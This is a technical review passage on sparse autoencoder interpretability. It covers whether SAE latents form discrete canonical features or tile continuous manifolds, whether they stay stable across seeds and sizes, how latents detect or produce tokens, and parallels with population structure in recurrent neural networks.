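A stricter test uses artificial data whose features are known in advance, an option neuroscientists don't have with real brains. Plascencia mixed 256 artificial features into 64 dimensions and made some of them appear only when a parent feature was present. None of 200 ordinary SAEs recovered the full set, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. In the best configuration, an average of 3.6% of the features had a closely matching latent of their own. Any hierarchy built from such latents would include few of the true features.

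The result may not carry over to the SAEs that researchers use in practice. The features were usually denser than in earlier artificial tests, and the SAEs had the simplest design. Recovery was no better when none of the features were nested, so the hierarchy was not the main obstacle. Plascencia also notes that other studies with artificial data found latents aligned with the true features, and that Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption in one of them.

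## Are network features discrete units or pieces of a continuum?

Plascencia used artificial data and could therefore tell which features the SAEs had missed. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, and there may be no fixed list of them to find. If a fixed list exists, better SAEs should come closer to it, and researchers can sort its features into families. But if some concepts vary continuously inside the network, an SAE has to cut them into pieces, and two SAEs may cut them in different places.

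Most of the evidence comes from training several SAEs on one network and comparing their latents. For some years, this evidence mostly counted against the idea that a network has a fixed list of features, but in October 2026 three researchers proposed a theory of discrete features that accounts for much of it.

### Latents that split or fall silent

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

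Splitting need not cause trouble. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that respond to words starting with L, one for the capital and one for the small letter. A researcher who notices both can treat them as a family. To find such splits, the team trained a classifier to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. They scored each classifier with

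F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. If one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split.

Absorption, in which a broad latent stays inactive on cases that a narrower one covers, is harder to notice. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not respond to "short". A latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's answer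 about the first letter. A family of only the latents that seem to mean "starts with S" would therefore have missed part of what the model uses.

The team also deliberately produced absorption in an SAE with four latents, trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present. Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE they tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

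### Is there a canonical list?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had lacked. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activate this latent than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

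A short list can be incomplete even if a full list exists, just as a small sample of cells misses rare types. The latents that did have counterparts raise a more serious doubt, because some resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colours. Six latents, one per colour and one per shape, can describe every object, but each object needs two of them. With nine latents, one for each pairing such as "blue square", each object needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, even though each combines a colour and a shape.

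To see whether real latents are combinations, the team trained an SAE on the 49,152 directions of another SAE instead of on activations. This meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where chance is 20%.

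The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. A direction can also be built from parts that the network never uses separately. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They found that making an SAE larger adds both missing features and combinations, so no size they tried gave a canonical list.

### The same data, a different seed

A stricter test of uniqueness trains SAEs of the same size on the same network and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the latents' decoder directions and once using their encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as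 shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 latents each on the small model Pythia-160M, and found that the two shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a universal list of the features a model uses.

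Individual latents vary widely around this average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents also damaged the reconstructions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

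As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different SAEs divide this region along different directions. They showed how this could happen using 100 artificial features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 squeezed into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles clustering a round cloud of cells, where each run finds the same cloud but cuts it at a different angle. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

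As training data increased to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned the same latents as one trained on more data.

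The stability of latents also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents in SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty, but these SAEs reconstructed activations less well than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stable latents therefore seem to reflect something the trained GPT-2 learned, but a high-scoring description doesn't prove that a latent does.

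### Circles, curves and tiles

Some latents may be unstable because the thing they describe has no natural parts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. The months also form a circle. Experiments that changed the activations indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

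A circle counts as a single two-dimensional feature because it cannot be split into simpler parts, not just because it takes up two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it separates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, and dog breeds exclude one another. Points on a circle, where *x*² + *y*² = 1, meet neither condition. The coordinates are dependent, since *y* must be 0 when *x* is 1, and they are not mutually exclusive, since both are active at most points.

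An SAE tends to split a circular feature among many latents, each active for a short stretch of the circle. It could represent the plane of the circle with only a few latents, but two of them would be active at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

Suppose a network used every point of a circle of radius 1, and an SAE had seven evenly spaced latents, only one of which could be active at a time. The points farthest from any latent would be 25.7° away, with a squared error of sin²(25.7°), or about 0.19. This worst error would fall to about 0.05 with 14 latents and 0.01 with 28. Each doubling would look like feature splitting, and no number of latents would be the correct one. K-means behaved the same way on the row of evenly spaced cells.

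Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs handle curved families of this kind. They call such a family a manifold, a smooth shape of few dimensions, such as a line, a circle or a curved surface. An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents, *S*, is enough to rebuild every point *x* on it:

‖*x* − (sum of *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over the latents in *S*)‖ ≤ ε

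where ‖ ‖ means length, ε is a small error, and *S* has no more latents than the number of dimensions the shape needs. The same latents are then in use everywhere on the manifold, and their activities change smoothly from point to point. The alternative is tiling, where each latent covers one region. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In shattering, the regions hardly overlap, and in dilution, many redundant latents overlap without any small group that covers the whole.

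They first tested SAEs on 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured these best when they could use about four latents at a time. The manifolds shattered when the SAEs could use fewer latents and became diluted when they could use many more. The team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations for years, temperatures, colours and ages form smooth curves and surfaces. None of the SAEs captured these compactly. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the team added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold needed, which is a sign of dilution.

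On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues compare these patterns to tuning curves in neuroscience, which show how strongly a neuron responds to each value of a variable such as the angle of a line. It takes many neurons together to give the exact angle.

Tiling makes latents hard to group because two tiles of the same shape may never be active together. Their Jaccard index would then be 0, although they belong to one family. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used an Ising model, which estimates how much each latent's activity raises or lowers the chance that another is active, after accounting for how common each one is and for the influence of the rest. Strong negative links count as evidence that two latents belong together, just as strong positive ones do. On nine latents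 from three known manifolds, this measure and conditional co-activation showed the three groups most clearly, while the similarity of directions did not. This was a small test, however, and Engels and colleagues had found their circles by clustering similar directions. The Ising method also found a family that nobody had picked out beforehand, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

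If concepts form manifolds, unstable latents are unsurprising, because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the whole manifold as the unit and a latent as a piece of it.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that discrete units exist and that SAEs find more of them as they grow. They start from a postulate. Let *h*(*x*) be a network's representation of an input *x*. Then there is a list of *M* directions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, the columns of a matrix *A*, such that for every input

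*h*(*x*) = *A* *z*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + …

where the activities *z*ᵢ(*x*) are never negative and at most *K* of them are above zero. The directions must also be different enough that no two sparse lists of activities produce nearly the same representation. In symbols, ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries.

This is close to what SAE researchers usually assume. The new result is a theorem about uniqueness. It requires every combination of *K* features to occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. Take a rival dictionary of *m* directions that also describes every input exactly and never uses more than *k* at once. The rival must be identical to *A*, apart from the order of its entries, if any of these conditions holds:

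- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*;
- *k* < *K*;
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*.

An identical dictionary would have *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*, so the last two conditions can never hold. Peng and colleagues call the features in the unique list atomic. No exact description can therefore use fewer features at a time than the atomic one, and a description with a shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many.

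The theorem does not apply to Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, because the features in it do not combine freely. No shape is both red and blue, and "blue" and "square" are always present at the same strength, so a single "blue square" direction can replace both. How far the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how freely the network's features combine.

In practice no SAE is large enough to hold every atom. The second main result, the recovery principle, says which atoms a smaller dictionary should find. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that atom *i* is active on an input, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the *m* most common. A dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* whenever

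*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that depends on how exact the recovery must be, but not on *m* or *M*. The result assumes that training comes reasonably close to the best possible reconstruction, that the SAE may use *K* latents at once, and that no atom occurs only in the company of another. As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, so larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

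The guarantee is weak. Suppose the probabilities fall off as 1/*i*², so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. *T*(*m*) is then roughly proportional to 1/*m*. Even if *C* were 1, the principle would guarantee recovery of only about the 64 most common atoms in a dictionary of 4,096, and about 362 in one of 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than that, and Peng and colleagues say that a stronger theorem may be possible.

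A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a narrow atom such as "dog" occurs only with a broad one such as "animal". Here the directions are no longer unique, because for any λ ≥ 0

*z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ = (*z*₁ + λ*z*₂)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*a*₂ − λ*a*₁)

where 1 stands for "animal" and 2 for "dog". The "dog" direction on the right differs from the one on the left, yet each feature is active on exactly the same inputs as before. So if the theory is right, the inputs that activate a latent are a safer guide to its place in a hierarchy than its direction is.

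### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which can be used, for example, to search for texts with similar meanings. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts, and allowed the larger SAEs to use more latents at once.

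The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would have a match in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the other model matched a direction in each of the five larger sizes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Splitting therefore did not replace most of these latents.

They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents. In one comparison, one SAE learned from text collections built on Wikipedia and the other from collections that were not. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches across pairs of training sets. Directions from principal component analysis, which depend on where a particular data set varies most, matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%, so similar data do not produce many matches with every method. However, principal component analysis is an easy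 baseline to beat, and the pairs that included the full training set shared some texts.

The theory's most surprising prediction was that a broad latent that splits in a medium-sized SAE should return in a large one, where there is room for both the broad atom and the narrow ones. The broad latent for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. The table shows what share of the words with each beginning activated it in the Gemini model's SAEs.

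| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. An SAE with only one latent available for pets will learn a mixture that responds to all of them. With two latents, it will learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither will respond to every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

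The broad "a" latent no longer disappeared at middle sizes when the team let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest. It may have disappeared earlier more because the limit on active latents was too strict than because of dictionary size. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse in sparser SAEs. But they also found more absorption in wider SAEs and doubted that changing the size or sparsity would fix it. Their SAEs may have been in the middle range where broad latents disappear, or language models may behave differently from embedding models.

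To show that latents in small SAEs are mixtures, Peng and colleagues treated the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. This weakens the account of molecules too, because a meta-SAE might break some of those latents down further, as it did the Einstein latent.

### Do the two sides conflict?

The percentages on the two sides are closer than they look, because the studies in this table changed different things. They all used a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for a match.

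| What differed between the SAEs | Network | Latents with a match | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Random seed | Pythia-160M | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Random seed | GPT-2 | 75% on average | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Training data, 50 million or 500 million tokens | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Training texts | Embedding models | 26–59% | Peng and colleagues |
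| Size, from 4,096 up to 131,072 | Embedding models | 69–73% | Peng and colleagues |

The figures of 30%, 42% and 29% are based on matches in both the encoder and the decoder, and the others on matches in the decoder only. The 4,096 latents in the last row are also a small and probably common set, which should be the easiest to find again under the recovery principle. A network could have a core of discrete features that most SAEs find and a large remainder that each SAE divides differently.

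Matching latents do not by themselves rule out a continuum. If two SAEs each tiled a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, every latent in one would lie within 25.7° of a latent in the other, however the tiles were rotated. The cosine of 25.7° is 0.90, so all seven would pass the threshold. Peng and colleagues partly address this with a second count, restricted to pairs in which neither latent resembled any other latent in the opposite dictionary. Neighbouring tiles would usually fail this test, but the shared portion across training texts hardly changed, at 25–57%. Most of the matches therefore seem to involve isolated directions, which are good candidates for discrete units, though two SAEs could still learn the same combination.

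The uniqueness theorem does not rule out circles either. To describe a circle around zero with activities that are never negative, a dictionary needs at least three directions in one plane, say 120° apart. These add up to zero, so activating all three equally gives the same result as activating none, which the postulate forbids. The three directions would also describe the circle just as well if they were rotated together by any angle. Peng and colleagues reply that a curve can arise without crowding directions into one plane if the activities of unrelated atoms are correlated. For example, the seven days could have separate directions, with Sunday's and Tuesday's weakly active whenever Monday's is active. They found small sets of latents that trace out curves for dates and colours in this way.

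Bhalla and colleagues can therefore describe a circle as one object, while Peng and colleagues can describe the same circle as a set of atoms whose activities are correlated. They disagree about what should happen as SAEs grow. If there are atoms, a family should stop splitting once the SAE has found them all, provided the SAE can use enough latents at once. If the family is a continuum and the SAE divides it into tiles, the tiles should keep getting smaller. Nobody has yet followed the families that look continuous, such as years or temperatures, through as wide a range of SAE sizes as Peng and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as the next place to test their theory.

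A more direct approach is to look between the supposed units, as neuroscientists do when they examine cells that lie between two t-types. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, did this for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activation for each day, then moved activations around it in equal steps and measured how the model's output changed. In layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The model was also least sensitive to small disturbances at the seven days.

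Gupta and colleagues then searched for inputs that fall between two days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had reported that an early hour shifts a day's position towards the day before, and a late hour towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues found this shift too, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the ring hardly affected the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Neither sentences that left the day uncertain nor nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages filled the gaps between days.

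The days thus seem to be seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. Their order around the circle is real, but the researchers drew the ring that connects them. This result also weakens an argument for manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues had moved activations from one day to the next in layer 19 and seen the output change smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that the change was smoother in layer 28 than in layer 2, and they expect late layers to represent the model's prediction more than the day itself. Blending two activations close to the output could produce a blend of two answers even if the model has no state in between.

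The days of the week are an easy case for discrete units, because there are only seven and each has its own name. Temperature would be a fairer test, because ordinary text contains values such as 20.5 degrees. If the network represents temperature continuously, the activation for 20.5 should lie between those for 20 and 21, and moving an activation through that range in an early layer should change the output gradually rather than in steps.

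## Do the members of a group play the same part in the computation?

Even if a network's features are discrete, researchers still have to decide which ones belong together. They often group latents by the text that activates them, but two latents activated by the same text can affect the model's output differently, much as neurons with similar firing patterns can belong to different t-types.

### Detecting a word and producing it

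Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call a latent an input feature if it mainly detects something in the text, and an output feature if it mainly influences what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they first applied the model's final step directly to each latent's direction, skipping any layers in between. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each latent.

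A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list. For the output score, the team amplified the latent while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and found the listed token that ranked highest as the next token. The score is the increase in

(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

where *p* is that token's probability, *r* its rank and *V* the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a token near the top, *r*/*V* is almost 0, so the score is roughly the increase in its probability.

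One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has a list of variants of "primary" and is active on that word. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model keep writing "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in layer 22, whose list consists of variants of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl with "her hair a mess". A program that grouped latents by their lists would put a latent that detects "hair" together with one that produces it.

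Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. Amplifying one of these, a latent for "contact", made the model write "lenses", a word that often follows it.

Both scores were low in the middle layers, so many latents fit neither label. These latents may mainly influence other latents, or they may do something that a list of 20 tokens cannot capture.

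Arad and colleagues used the output score to choose latents for steering, which means amplifying a latent to change what the model writes. When they kept only latents with high output scores, the average number of listed tokens in a short continuation rose from about 0.5 to more than 1. Some of this rise is expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark that also grades whether the text is fluent and follows the instructions. They report a two- to threefold gain there, but that gain is over scores that earlier researchers had published. In their own runs, adding the filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

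The direction of a latent is also related to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares latents with a "probing direction", which a classifier uses to recognise the behaviour that the researchers want to produce. Latents whose directions are close to the probing direction tend to steer about equally well. This is a reason to group the narrow latents produced by feature splitting, at least for steering, but it does not show that they each have the same effect in every context.

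### Removing one latent in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether even a single latent has a consistent effect. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes the latent in many contexts and records how the model's output changes each time. The output consists of logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The effect of removing latent *j* in context *c* is

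Δ*ⱼ*(*c*) = φ(*R*₋*ⱼ*(*c*)) − φ(*R*(*c*))

where *R*(*c*) is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, *R*₋*ⱼ*(*c*) is the same reconstruction with latent *j* set to zero, and φ stands for the rest of the model, which turns an activation into logits. Because both terms start from a reconstruction, the SAE's own errors do not count as an effect of the latent.

In the layer where the SAE sits, removing a latent always moves the activation opposite to the latent's direction. Later layers combine this change with information from the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the logits can differ between contexts.

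To classify the effects, Hoang and colleagues scaled each to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. If the average is close to 1, the latent pushes the logits in nearly the same direction in every context, and they call the pattern a directed ray. The average can be low even when the pattern is simple. For example, if two of four effects point one way along a line and two point the other way, two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have −1, so the average is −0.33. FEGA therefore also tests whether the effects lie along one line, form a few separate directions, or stay within a few dimensions. When none of these patterns fits, it may label the effects diffuse or leave them unlabeled.

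The team studied three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One was a standard ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty, one was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, and one was a Matryoshka SAE.

The researchers compared latents they expected to be either value-like or pointer-like, terms based on a distinction in programming. A value-like latent carries information that stays the same across contexts. For example, a latent for Paris may matter both in text about capitals and in text about tourism. A pointer-like latent supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies.

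To find value-like latents, the team used a task about cities and countries. The model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and an automatic search looks for a small set of latents that can change the answer to Japan when their values are replaced with those from a prompt about Tokyo. The change should not affect other facts about Paris, such as its language.

For pointer-like latents they used four other tasks:

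- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same random words;
- giving the label that the prompt has attached to certain words;
- completing rules about made-up words such as "storpist";
- translating a word after a few examples, which also requires stored knowledge.

A latent qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and was similarly common across the task's prompt templates.

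| Pattern of effects | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all three SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| One line both ways, or several directions | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| No label | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
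| Number classified | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

The table leaves out another 8,750 value-like latents that had fewer than eight usable effects. A pointer-like latent counts once for each task in which it qualified.

Almost no latent of either kind had one consistent direction of effect. The clearest difference is that value-like latents much more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. Of the 80 pointer-like cases that received a label, 74 had diffuse effects. The other 159 had no label, so their pattern is unknown, and Hoang and colleagues' description of pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse applies only to the labelled cases.

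The comparison also doesn't separate differences in role from differences between the tasks. The copying prompts have many possible answers, while the city prompts ask only for countries, so latents with similar roles might still have had more varied effects on the copying prompts.

### A consistent role without a consistent effect

A latent that always does the same job can still have diffuse effects. Suppose a latent passes on the word to copy and raises its logit by 2. If the word can be "apple", "car" or "ring", removing the latent changes the three logits by (−2, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0) or (0, 0, −2), depending on which word is correct. Every pair of these effects has a cosine similarity of 0, and with a thousand possible words the effects would spread over a thousand dimensions. Yet removing the latent always lowers the correct word's logit by 2, so measuring that change would reveal a common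 role that is not apparent from the directions of the effects.

A latent that merely disturbed the model would also have diffuse effects, so such effects do not prove that a latent has this role. Hoang and colleagues therefore removed each task's selected latents together and compared the result with removing equally many other latents of similar activity. With the TopK SAE, removing the nine latents selected for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing the other sets left it at 94% on average. Removing the selected latents did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one combination accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. Each set therefore matters as a whole, but individual members may still be unnecessary.

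Some of the latents also work across tasks. In the TopK SAE, four of the five latents selected for copying were also among the nine selected for labelling. None of the latents selected for the four pointer-like tasks were also selected for changing a city's country. A supernode of pointer-like latents could therefore be a sound group even if its members promote different words on different prompts.

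Mouse brains seem to reuse a memory process, according to *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*. The mice had to compare two stimuli and respond after a delay. In the prefrontal cortex, the same set of activity patterns held the first stimulus in memory between the two stimuli and later held the planned response. A researcher who grouped these patterns only by the information they carried might have assigned them to two different functions.

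### One population or several?

A computation might not need distinct types of unit. Neuroscientists have studied this in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that past inputs can affect later activity. They train these networks on tasks from animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or choosing between two stimuli. Researchers can read and change every connection in these networks, which they can't do in a brain.

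Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) tested whether such networks need several populations of units. They redrew every unit's connections at random, either from one statistical cloud or from several, and checked whether the network could still do the task. If one cloud is enough, the task does not need distinct populations, although the units can still differ from one another. According to the talk abstract in *Population Structure*, a page in World Wide's listing of scientific talks, networks could do various tasks with a fully random population structure, but they needed several populations for tasks that require a flexible mapping from inputs to outputs.

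Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, explain why a context-dependent choice needs such groups. An animal might see moving coloured dots and have to judge their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. The network must pass on the relevant property and block the other, so different units have to carry motion and colour to the output.

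As an invented example, a network with eight units receives two numbers, *A* and *B*, and a cue that indicates which one to report. The cue adds 3 to the input of each unit in one set of four and subtracts 3 from the input of each unit in the other. Negative totals become zero, so only one set is active at a time. In both sets, the four units' weights from *A* and *B* are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). However, a unit's output weight equals its weight from *A* in the set for *A* and its weight from *B* in the set for *B*.

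If *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 1, the four active units have values of 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5 whichever set is on. Dividing the weighted sum by 4 gives

cue for *A*: (4.5 + 2.5 − 3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.5

cue for *B*: (4.5 − 2.5 + 3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1

Suppose we build a large network by drawing all its units from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same overall averages and correlations. The output weights would be equally related to *A* and *B* whatever the cue, so the network would always output their average, 0.75. If we instead drew the units from two clouds, one for each set, the outputs would again be close to 0.5 and 1.

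In the original network, both sets contain the same four patterns of response to *A* and *B*. Clustering the units by these responses would pair each unit with one from the other set that passes on a different number. A method that also compared the units' effects, as Arora and colleagues did for the units of a language model, would be more likely to separate the paired units.

The starting weights can affect whether the groups are also visible in the responses. Ostojic and Fusi describe simple networks that learned the context-dependent choice and had groups in their connections whether their output weights started large or small. When the output weights started large, training changed little besides those weights, and the units kept responding to random mixtures of the two stimuli. When they started small, training changed the input weights as well, and groups also appeared in the responses.

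A cortical region that fails Posani and colleagues' clustering test might therefore still contain groups of neurons that differ in their connections. The network models show only that such groups are possible, so finding out whether they exist requires measuring the connections.

### What a second population adds

The theory behind these tests dates from 2020. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, studied networks whose connections follow a few simple patterns. The strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i* is

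*J*ᵢⱼ = (*m*ᵢ⁽¹⁾*n*ⱼ⁽¹⁾ + … + *m*ᵢ⁽ᴿ⁾*n*ⱼ⁽ᴿ⁾) / *N*

where *N* is the number of units and *R*, the rank, is the number of patterns. The *n* values determine how the network reads its own activity, and the *m* values determine how it feeds the result back. A unit is then a point whose coordinates are its *m* and *n* values and its weights from outside inputs. A population is a bell-shaped cloud of such points.

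The state of such a network, leaving aside outside inputs, comes down to *R* numbers, however many units it has. With one pattern there is a single number, κ. For a single cloud centred on zero, κ stops changing when

κ = σ κ *g*(κ)

where σ is the covariance between *m* and *n*, and *g*(κ) measures how strongly the average unit still reacts to a change in its input. As κ moves away from zero, more units approach their maximum activity and *g* falls. Apart from κ = 0, the equation therefore holds at only one distance from zero, once on the positive side and once on the negative. The network can remember one of two choices, but not one of four.

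Beiran and colleagues showed that a single population has at most two stable states, even if the rank is higher. With enough populations, a network of rank *R* can approximate any behaviour that *R* changing numbers can describe. Adding patterns of connection therefore cannot overcome the limit that the number of populations sets on what a network can do.

These populations may not all be types with clear borders, because several overlapping clouds can also approximate a single distribution of some other shape, including a continuum. A network that fails with one bell-shaped cloud but works with three may need a more complicated distribution of units, with or without gaps.

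### Clusters that serve several tasks

Earlier research looked for groups of units with similar responses. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 related tasks and clustered its units by how much their activity varied in each task. Silencing a cluster impaired performance on some tasks but not others, and the impaired tasks shared a computation. The clusters thus helped to predict what the units did, but Yang and colleagues did not establish how the units did it.

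Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied networks trained on 15 similar tasks. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding, and clustered the units by their activity in each period. The clusters carried out dynamical motifs, their term for patterns of activity over time that each do one job. For instance, the network used the same ring of resting states in several tasks that required it to remember a direction, and the position on the ring represented the direction.

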